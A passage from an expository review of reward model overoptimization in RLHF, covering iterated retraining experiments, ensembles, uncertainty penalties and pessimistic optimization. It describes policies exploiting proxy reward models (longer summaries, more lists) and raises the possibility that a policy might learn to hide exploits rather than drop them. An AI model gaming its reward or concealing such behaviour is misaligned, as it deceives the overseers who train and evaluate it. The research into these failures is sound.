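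The law also assumes that nobody uses earlier results to decide which responses to compare. Developers can get past its data limit by optimizing the policy, comparing the better responses it now produces, and then repeating this. Aouad and colleagues leave this adaptive data collection to future work.

### The predicted gain from retraining

According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), developers who use RLHF in production already keep updating their preference data, reward models and evaluation prompts.

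Gao and colleagues used their formula for reinforcement learning to predict what this should achieve. Suppose training consists of k rounds, each with a reward model trained on fresh comparisons, and each round moves the policy a distance of d/k, where distance is the square root of KL divergence. They assume that the coefficients a and b are the same in every round and that the distances add up. The total gain is then

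k·(d/k)·(a − b·log(d/k)) = d(a − b·log d) + b·d·log k

The last term, b·d·log k, is the benefit of retraining. With the invented values a = 1 and b = 0.25, a single run peaks at a distance of about 20 with a gain of 5.0. Four rounds covering the same total distance would gain 12.0. If each of the four rounds went as far as the single run, the total distance would be 80 and the gain 20, because each round adds the same gain in this formula.

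Gao and colleagues warn that this cannot continue for arbitrarily large k, because their formula should fail at very short distances. They also note that retraining leaves the a term unchanged and so does not remove the loss from mild noise, though they did not run the experiment.

### Four rounds in practice

In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) tested repeated rounds of RLHF using a policy with 410 million parameters, proxy reward models with 70 million and 160 million, and a gold reward model with 7 billion. In each of four rounds, the latest policy generated pairs of responses to 1,000 prompts and the gold model labelled them. The researchers then trained a new proxy and optimized a policy against it for 6,000 PPO steps.

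In the first round, the gold reward collapsed below zero once the divergence passed about 200 nats. By the fourth round, it stayed positive even at high divergence, as long as each round's policy started again from the original model. This was true whether the new proxy learned from all the comparisons so far, a sample of them, or only the latest 1,000.

The version that used only the latest 1,000 comparisons is the most informative, because its fourth proxy had no more data than its first. The main difference was that the responses in the fourth proxy's data came from an optimized policy. Fresh comparisons can therefore prevent the collapse without increasing the amount of data, as the generalization explanation predicts. The result also shows that 1,000 comparisons can be enough to train a useful proxy, so the threshold of 2,000 isn't universal. However, the researchers ran this version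 with only four random seeds, compared with eight for the others.

Pooling the comparisons from all rounds worked best, especially between 50 and 200 nats. Some of that advantage must come from the larger dataset, but how much is unknown because Wolf and colleagues did not train a proxy on 4,000 comparisons from the original policy.

Some overoptimization remained after four rounds of retraining in every version, and most versions improved little after the third. The researchers also compared the full distributions of proxy and gold scores, since averages can hide errors among the highest-scoring responses. In every round, the two distributions became more alike at first, then moved apart again at high KL divergence. Each new proxy was reliable near the responses it had learned from, but the policy eventually moved beyond them.

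These results don't fit the assumptions behind b·d·log k very well. Under the formula, each round continues from the previous round's policy. When Wolf and colleagues trained this way, using a sample of the comparisons from all rounds, the policy overoptimized again in the second round, and its average gold reward never rose above zero in the third or fourth. They attribute this to a loss of variety in the policy's responses, which limited how much later rounds could improve it. Starting each round partway between the previous round's starting and final policies worked better, but runs that had overoptimized badly still did not recover.

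In the most successful version, every round began from the original model, so distances did not accumulate across rounds. Because the improvement came from better proxies, the coefficients did not stay constant either. Still, this was a harsh test of the prediction, because Gao and colleagues imagined many short rounds, and these were long enough for the first to go far past its peak. Under their formula too, a round that goes more than e times the peak distance leaves the model worse than it was when the round began.

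### Retraining every 64 comparisons

Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, came closer to the ideal of many short rounds. Working at Google DeepMind, they trained a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model, with a reward model based on the much larger Gemini 1.5 Pro standing in for human labellers. They compared several ways of using up to 200,000 comparisons:

- *Offline* training collects every comparison from the initial policy, then trains one reward model and one policy.
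- *Periodic* training starts both again from their initial states after every 25,600 comparisons, using all the data so far, with new responses from the latest policy.
- *Online* training makes small updates to both after every 64 comparisons.

Periodic and online training both did much better than offline training with the same number of comparisons. A fourth method, also online, chose the pairs whose labels it was most uncertain about and did best. It needed fewer than 20,000 comparisons to match offline training with 200,000. The researchers project that with a million comparisons it would match offline training with a billion, but a billion is 5,000 times as many as they gave the offline method.

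Even at its peak, the offline policy was worse than the policies trained on fresh comparisons. Asghari and colleagues found that peak by saving the policy at intervals and keeping the version with the highest win rate on a set of test prompts, as judged by the stand-in for human labellers. A decline after the peak therefore can't explain the whole gap, so fresh data must also have raised the peak.

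Yet fresh data did not make training stable. Earlier online methods improved for a while and then "tank", in the researchers' word, even though new labels kept arriving. A lower learning rate only delayed this. The cure was a change to the policy's update. Their method compares a response y with another response y′ and changes the probability of y in proportion to

P(y preferred to y′) − ½ + ε

Without ε, training lowers the probability of a response that the reward model predicts will lose by as much as it raises the probability of the winner. Adding a small positive ε shifted training toward raising the probability of the policy's own responses, and the collapse disappeared.

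Asghari and colleagues don't explain why this works. Pushing down losing responses may move probability to responses that nobody has compared, as can happen with DPO. They stopped the collapse without giving the reward model better data, so some declines that look like overoptimization may come partly from the way the policy learns.

### Whether retraining makes robustness unnecessary

These experiments bear on a dispute about FAR.AI's research agenda, which treats the exploitation of reward models as a serious obstacle to alignment. Critics object that each reward model only has to be accurate, on average, about the current policy's responses until the next batch of labels arrives, rather than withstand unlimited optimization. If the policy finds an exploit, it appears in the responses that people judge, they mark it down, and the next reward model penalizes it. Each update makes a little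 more optimization safe. The developer deploys the policy, not the reward model, so any exploits that remain in the last reward model do harm only if the policy has learned to use them.

On this view, a reward model with poor worst-case accuracy only makes training less efficient, because people have to supply more labels. Critics add that larger models have so far needed fewer labels, and that developers have a commercial incentive to reduce the number of labels further.

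Defenders of the agenda accept much of this for ordinary RLHF but think the number of labels needed could become impractical. If people have to correct nearly every exploit separately, that number might grow exponentially with the difficulty of the task, but it might grow only linearly if the reward model generalized well from each correction. The policy could then find exploits faster than people can label them, as Gleave and colleagues feared. The danger would be greatest when developers train a model to do something new, because that takes much more optimization than bringing out an ability it already has.

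The evidence so far is mildly encouraging, because it suggests that not every exploit needs its own correction. Bukharin and colleagues needed only about 2,000 adversarial pairs to defeat their own attack, and Wolf and colleagues prevented a collapse with 1,000 fresh comparisons at a time. But both experiments used tasks that language models can already do.

Correction may also come too late, because a policy that has earned rewards for exploiting its reward model might learn to hide the behaviour instead of giving it up. Critics doubt that a brief period of exploitation would have such lasting effects. Wolf and colleagues found that badly overoptimized policies seldom recovered, but they attributed this to a loss of variety and found no sign of concealment. A developer can avoid both problems by restarting from an earlier policy, but must then repeat the optimization.

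The critics' argument also depends on people recognizing exploits. In Wen and colleagues' experiments, people approved more wrong answers after RLHF than before. If labellers make the same mistake as the reward model, fresh comparisons will reinforce the exploit. Both sides agree that human judgement has to be reliable, but the simulated experiments can't test whether it is, because the gold model's labels are correct by definition.

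### When the policy does the searching

Retraining also blurs the distinction between ordinary data collection and adversarial training. Suppose a reward model overrates responses with a certain flaw. A comparison can correct this directly only if one of its two responses has the flaw and the other doesn't. If both responses come from the same policy, the number of useful comparisons depends on how common the flaw has become.

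| Share of the policy's responses with the flaw | Useful comparisons out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.2 |
| 1% | 20 |
| 10% | 180 |
| 50% | 500 |
| 99% | 20 |
| 100% | 0 |

At first, labelling a random sample almost never reveals the flaw. As the policy learns to exploit it, it produces more responses that show the flaw, and 1,000 comparisons are plenty. If the developer waits until every response shows the flaw, comparing those responses with each other no longer helps, and the developer would have to pair them with responses from an earlier policy, much as Bukharin and colleagues paired their attacks with ordinary responses.

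The flawed responses are fresh data because they come from the current policy and were rare or absent in the original dataset. They are also adversarial examples because the policy produces them in response to the reward model's mistakes. Correcting them successfully therefore can't show whether overoptimization is a robustness failure or a generalization failure.

The developer's choice of which responses to send to the labellers determines how adversarial the data are. In the ordinary online method of Asghari and colleagues, the policy generates 16 responses to each prompt and the labeller compares two chosen at random. A developer who instead asked for labels on the responses with the highest reward-model scores, which are the most likely to be overrated, would be using the policy as the attacker in adversarial training.

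## What uncertainty estimates achieve

New labels and adversarial examples both work by correcting the reward model. A developer can also leave the model's errors in place and keep the policy away from them. If the harmful errors lie where training data are sparse, the developer has to estimate which scores are unreliable and optimize those scores cautiously.

A single reward model doesn't supply that estimate. It gives a probability that one response will be preferred to another, but 50% can mean either that labellers split evenly over many similar pairs or that the dataset contained no similar pair. *RewardUQ* (2026), a systematic comparison of reward models that estimate their own uncertainty, focuses on *epistemic* uncertainty, the kind that arises from limited preference data. More data can reduce this uncertainty but won't make labellers agree.

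### Combining several scores

The most common uncertainty estimate is the disagreement within an ensemble of reward models. Averaging their scores is the simplest way to combine them, but one large overestimate can outweigh several sound scores. Two cautious alternatives are to take the minimum score or to subtract the standard deviation from the mean. The table applies all three rules to invented scores from three reward models.

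| Response | Scores | Mean | Minimum | Mean minus standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0, 1.1, 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.92 |
| B | 2.5, 0.2, 0.3 | 1.0 | 0.2 | −0.06 |
| C | 2.0, 2.1, 1.9 | 2.0 | 1.9 | 1.92 |

A and B tie on the mean, and both cautious rules prefer A. Suppose that response C is poor, with a gold reward of 0.5, but all three models overrate it by about 1.5 points. Every rule ranks C first. Its scores are as close together as A's, so their spread doesn't reveal the error.

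The cautious rules also require the models' scores to be on the same scale, which the Bradley-Terry loss doesn't ensure. If every score from the first model were 3 points lower, the minimum would be −2.0 for A and −0.5 for B. Both cautious rules would then pick B, although no model's ranking had changed. Eisenstein and colleagues prevented this by adding a small penalty on the squared sum of the two scores in each training pair, which pulls every model's scores toward zero.

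### Two experiments with different conclusions

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) reported in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* that cautious ensembles practically eliminate the decline. They repeated Gao and colleagues' design with open models, using a 1.4-billion-parameter policy, a 7-billion-parameter gold model and, in the main runs, 44-million-parameter proxies. The five proxies in each ensemble were trained on the same comparisons and differed only in the initial values of the scoring layer and the order of the data. The cautious ensembles scored each response by the lowest of the five proxy scores, or by their mean minus a multiple of their variance. In some runs, they reversed 25% of the training labels to imitate disagreement among people.

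In best-of-n with up to 12,500 draws (8.4 nats), gold reward never declined under either cautious rule, and it declined under the plain mean only when the labels were noisy. The ensembles' final gold reward was up to about 30% higher than the average single proxy's with clean labels and up to about 75% higher with noisy ones. These gaps include whatever gold reward the single proxies had lost since their peaks. The plain mean also outperformed the single proxies, which suggests that part of the benefit came from averaging rather than caution.

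Under PPO, the cautious rules reduced the decline but eliminated it only when combined with a small KL penalty (β = 0.01). With noisy labels, a single proxy needed a penalty 20 times as strong, which considerably lowered the gold reward.

Eisenstein and colleagues reached a more negative conclusion with real human preferences. They also used ensembles of five reward models, built in two ways. Members of a *pretrain ensemble* had different random seeds from the start of pretraining, while members of a *finetune ensemble* shared their pretraining and differed only in the seed used for preference training. In one comparison, the largest of these reward models were used to select summaries by best-of-n, with each ensemble using the mean of its members' scores. A bigger reward model rated the selected summary above an ordinary one 85.3% of the time for a single reward model, 87.3% for a finetune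 ensemble and 90% for a pretrain ensemble.

The choice of rule for combining the reward models' scores made little difference. The mean was usually the best or close to it, and the minimum was worse overall, though cautious rules did slightly better with smaller reward models on the summarization task. Under reinforcement learning, the larger reward model's score fell most often for policies trained against a single reward model. For pretrain ensembles, it fell only when the members were the smallest size. But policies trained against ensembles still wrote far more lists and longer summaries, because every member of the ensemble rewarded these changes.

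Several differences in design help to explain the disagreement.

- **Labels.** Coste and colleagues reversed labels at random, which favours no particular kind of response. Human preferences lean toward features such as length, and any reward model trained on them can learn the same leaning. If a gold model has such a leaning, the experiment counts it as correct.
- **Length of training.** Coste and colleagues ran PPO for 3,000 steps in most experiments. Eisenstein and colleagues trained roughly to convergence at each strength of the KL penalty, and point out that a policy partway through a run may not yet have found the highest reward available at its KL divergence.
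- **Size.** Small reward models probably make more errors of their own, which an ensemble can cancel. Coste and colleagues did still find worthwhile gains with proxies of 1.3 billion parameters.

The two studies' results also agree more than their conclusions do. Neither study found a decline when a cautious ensemble guided best-of-n sampling, and in both, reinforcement learning could still overoptimize an ensemble.

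### Errors that every member shares

Averaging works on only one part of the error. Averaging k reward models divides the variance of the error peculiar to each model by k, but leaves the error common to all of them as it was. Among Eisenstein and colleagues' summaries, another model saw only 76% of the apparent gain from selection, and the other 24% was peculiar to the selecting model. By the formula given earlier, averaging five models with different pretraining should raise the 76% to

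0.76 / (0.76 + 0.24/5) = 94%

A sixth or seventh model would add little. Coste and colleagues likewise found that ensembles of four models usually did about as well as ensembles of five. The 94% includes gains that come from mistakes the models share, as well as gains in true quality.

*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) treats the errors of k evaluators as a vector and splits it into a component that is the same for every evaluator and a remainder made up of their differences. Disagreement measures only the differences, so it can't detect the shared component. For example, raising every evaluator's score for a response by 10 points would leave the standard deviation of the scores unchanged.

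Using evaluators with less in common should reduce the error they share, but perhaps not by enough. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) trained a model on grade-school mathematics problems, using the average judgement of four language models from different families as the reward. The reward rose more smoothly than with one evaluator, but accuracy improved at first and then fell while the reward kept rising. This shows that diverse evaluators are not sufficient protection by themselves. It is not a clean test of shared error, because a policy can also raise a plain mean by exploiting a single evaluator, and one of the four was the model in training.

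Ensembles also require more compute, since every member has to score every response. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) replaced three separate reward models with one network that had three scoring layers, and reached a similar gold reward. The three layers read the same hidden state, so this design doesn't reduce errors that originate there.

### Distance from the training data

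Eisenstein and colleagues suggest a reason for the shared errors. Earlier research had found that ensembles estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between classes but underestimate it far from the training data. A policy can therefore move into regions where all the reward models extrapolate in the same wrong way. Eisenstein and colleagues recommend uncertainty estimates that account for distance from the preference data. Such estimates could in principle flag response C even though the three models agree about it.

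Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024) developed one such estimate in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*. It starts from the hidden state, here written e, which the reward model multiplies by the weights of its last layer, φ, to get the score. Zhang and colleagues assume that pretraining has made e broadly reliable and that most of the doubt concerns φ, which depends on the preference data alone. Their estimate of the uncertainty is

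U = b·√( eᵀ M⁻¹ e )

where M is the sum of e·eᵀ over all responses in the preference data, plus a small constant on its diagonal, and b sets the overall scale. Suppose that 10,000 training responses point in one direction of this space and four point in another, all with length 1. A new response of length 1 then has an uncertainty of about b/√10,000 = 0.01b in the first direction and b/√4 = 0.5b in the second. The calculation needs only one reward model and is cheap.

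The test used a 7-billion-parameter proxy and a 13-billion-parameter gold model. During PPO, the uncertainty estimate, U, rose as the gap between proxy and gold reward widened. An ensemble of three 3-billion-parameter models, with about the same total size as the proxy, tracked the gap less well on Reddit summaries, and using five such models did not fix this.

The estimate misses any difference between responses that e doesn't capture, so two responses that differ in quality but have nearly the same e get nearly the same uncertainty. It also sums over individual responses, although comparisons give information only about the differences between them. If both responses in every pair share some feature, that feature counts as well covered in M, even though no labeller ever judged its value.

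Zhang and colleagues use the estimate in a method called AdvPO. For each policy, it considers all the weights φ within a confidence region around the trained ones, takes those that make the policy look worst relative to a set of reference responses, and improves the policy under those weights:

maximize over π: min over φ in the region of ( E[r_φ(policy's responses)] − E[r_φ(reference responses)] ) − β·KL

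AdvPO is less severe than penalizing each response separately. If two responses lie in opposite directions along a poorly covered feature, separate penalties lower both scores. But any change in the reward model's weights that lowers one score raises the other by the same amount, so AdvPO does not penalize a policy that gives both responses equally often.

The next comparison used real preference data. GPT-4 and human labellers compared the resulting policies, and the remaining percentages were mostly ties.

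| AdvPO against | Dialogue: wins | Dialogue: losses | Summaries: wins | Summaries: losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 31.0% | 20.0% | 75% | 18% |
| PPO with reference responses | 35.5% | 25.0% | 55% | 39% |
| AdvPO without reference responses | 36.5% | 30.5% | 74% | 17% |
| The same estimate as a separate penalty on each response | 36.0% | 24.5% | 67% | 30% |
| Three 3-billion-parameter models, with a separate penalty on each response | 43.0% | 30.5% | 77% | 20% |

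AdvPO won every comparison, but its largest margins probably come more from the reference responses than from the uncertainty estimates. On summaries, it beat a version of itself without reference responses by as much as it beat ordinary PPO. When PPO also had the reference responses, AdvPO's margin over it fell from 57 points to 16. The reference responses mattered less on dialogue, where their quality varied.

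Newer methods change both how uncertainty is estimated and how training uses it. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) estimates uncertainty with conformal prediction, which uses errors on held-out examples to set intervals wide enough to contain a chosen share of the true values. It gives uncertain rewards less influence on the policy's updates and reports less reward hacking on three preference datasets. But the standard guarantee for such intervals assumes that new cases resemble the held-out ones, and optimization gradually makes them differ. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) reports 93.6% fewer incidents of reward hacking when it discounts rewards by two kinds of uncertainty, including uncertainty about the human preferences themselves. That figure comes from a simple grid-world task, so it is weak evidence about language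 models.

### When to act on disagreement

A penalty on uncertainty helps only if uncertain responses tend to be worse. Bukharin and colleagues checked this with two reward models in their synthetic set-up. The correlation between their uncertainty measure and the gold reward was −0.05 on ordinary responses from the reference policy and −0.70 on responses from the attacking policy. A linear fit on uncertainty therefore explains about 0.25% of the variation in gold reward among the ordinary responses and 49% among the attacking policy's responses.

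Near the reference policy, disagreement between the two models carries almost no information about quality. Penalizing it from the first training step would lower the rewards of good and bad responses alike, which adds noise to the reward signal. High disagreement is more useful as a warning. When it passes a threshold, a developer could stop the run, have people judge the responses concerned, or leave them out of training. *RewardUQ* cites work that filters out uncertain samples and work that penalizes them.

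The −0.70 correlation needs some discounting because it partly shows that the second model was right about the responses. The attack rewards very low scores from that model, so strong disagreement mostly meant that it had given a very low score. Bukharin and colleagues did not report the correlation for a policy that had overoptimized in the ordinary way, the case developers face most often.

Coste and colleagues' results suggest that applying a penalty throughout training can still be worthwhile. With noisy labels, the variance among their five proxies grew to about 2.5 times its starting value when the policy optimized the mean, but rose only about 20% when the reward included the penalty. The penalty may help little on ordinary responses but still discourage the policy from moving toward responses on which the proxies disagree.

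Uncertainty could also guide which comparisons to collect, but the evidence is mixed. According to *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, Gleave and Irving found in 2022 that choosing pairs by an ensemble's disagreement did no better than choosing at random. Eisenstein and colleagues report that Gleave and Irving suspected the ensemble's shared pretraining was the cause. Asghari and colleagues later got their best results by requesting the labels that were most uncertain.

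### When caution provably succeeds

In *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023) proved that pessimism can succeed where plain optimization fails. They assume that the true reward is a weighted sum of d known features of the response, with unknown weights. The plain method finds the weights that make the labels most probable and chooses the response that scores highest under those weights. The pessimistic method considers a set of weights around that estimate, wide enough to include the true weights with probability 1 − δ, and judges each policy by the lowest average reward that any weights in the set give it.

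There is a case with four possible responses in which the plain method falls short of the best response by at least 0.1 on average, for any number of comparisons n above one. With probability 1 − δ, the pessimistic method falls short by at most C·log(1/δ)/√n, where C is a constant.

The plain method can go wrong when a worse response wins a comparison by luck. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a response that is 1 point worse than its rival still wins 27% of the time. If it appears in only one comparison and wins, the best-fitting weights place it as far above its rival as the model allows. The plain method may then choose it, however much data there are about other responses. Pessimism instead scores the response at the low end of the wide range of scores that one comparison leaves possible.

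For the general case, the bound on the pessimistic method's shortfall is, up to a constant,

(1/γ)·√( (d + log(1/δ)) / n ) × (how thinly the data cover the best policy's responses)

The last factor refers only to the best policy. The data don't have to cover bad responses, because the method avoids responses whose quality the data leave uncertain. The same bound holds with any other policy in place of the best one, so the method does nearly as well as any policy that the data cover well. It may miss excellent responses that are unlike any in the comparisons.

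Pessimism also can't get past the ceiling that Aouad and colleagues derived under their assumptions, because that ceiling applies to every way of using a given set of comparisons. Pessimism can prevent the gold reward from falling, but it adds no information about which responses are good.

The guarantee is weaker for real language models than it looks. The factor 1/γ grows exponentially with the range of possible scores. It is about 5 if scores must lie between −1 and 1, and about 150 if they can lie between −5 and 5. The proof also requires that the model can represent the true reward. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, describes reward hacking as decision-making under model misspecification, which means that this requirement fails. The set of plausible weights may then exclude the true reward, and the lowest reward in the set can still be too high,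 as Response C shows on a small scale.

Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that their algorithm may not be directly usable with neural networks. They suggest approximations and argue that their analysis justifies the KL penalty as a way to keep the policy near responses that the data cover. But the penalty measures distance from the reference policy, and Eisenstein and colleagues note that the responses in preference data usually come from other sources. In Gao and colleagues' experiment, the responses did come from the reference policy, and the penalty still did no better than early stopping.

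The same mismatch affects pessimistic versions of DPO. Two proposals from 2024 assumed either that the comparisons came from the reference policy or that the developer had another policy close to the one that produced them. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) makes neither assumption, so its theory also applies to comparisons collected from unknown models.

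### A worst case over reward models

People usually justify pessimism by appealing to distribution shift, as Zhang and colleagues do, but it is a worst-case calculation, like adversarial training. Adversarial training searches for the response on which a fixed reward model errs most, whereas pessimism searches a set of plausible reward models for the one that rates a fixed set of the policy's responses lowest.

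Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) make the connection explicit in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*. They imagine an adversary that shifts probability toward the lower of the plausible scores and pays a KL cost for doing so. With the same β as in the policy's own KL penalty, the resulting reward is

r̃ = −β·log( average of e^(−r/β) )

where the average runs over the plausible scores, such as those of an ensemble. As β grows, r̃ approaches the mean, and as β shrinks, it approaches the minimum. For a large but finite β, it is roughly the mean minus the variance divided by 2β. The earlier rules are therefore limits or approximations of one formula. Response B would get 0.95 at β = 10, 0.60 at β = 1 and 0.21 at β = 0.01. A developer who loosens the KL penalty should therefore also become more pessimistic, moving from something like the mean toward the minimum.

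The remedy draws on both explanations, so its success alone doesn't support either one. Which kind of uncertainty estimate works best is more informative. Disagreement within an ensemble can expose errors specific to one reward model, including the scattered errors that the robustness explanation emphasizes. Distance from the training data can also expose errors that all the models share, as long as the responses are unlike that data.

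Zhang and colleagues trained policies with a separate penalty on each response, based on uncertainty estimated from either distance or an ensemble's disagreement. The policy trained with the distance estimate beat the one trained with the ensemble estimate by 39.5% to 31.0% on dialogue and by 64% to 26% on summaries. This slightly favours the generalization explanation, but the distance estimate came from one reward model with 7 billion parameters and the ensemble estimate from three with 3 billion each, so the larger model's better scores may account for the difference.
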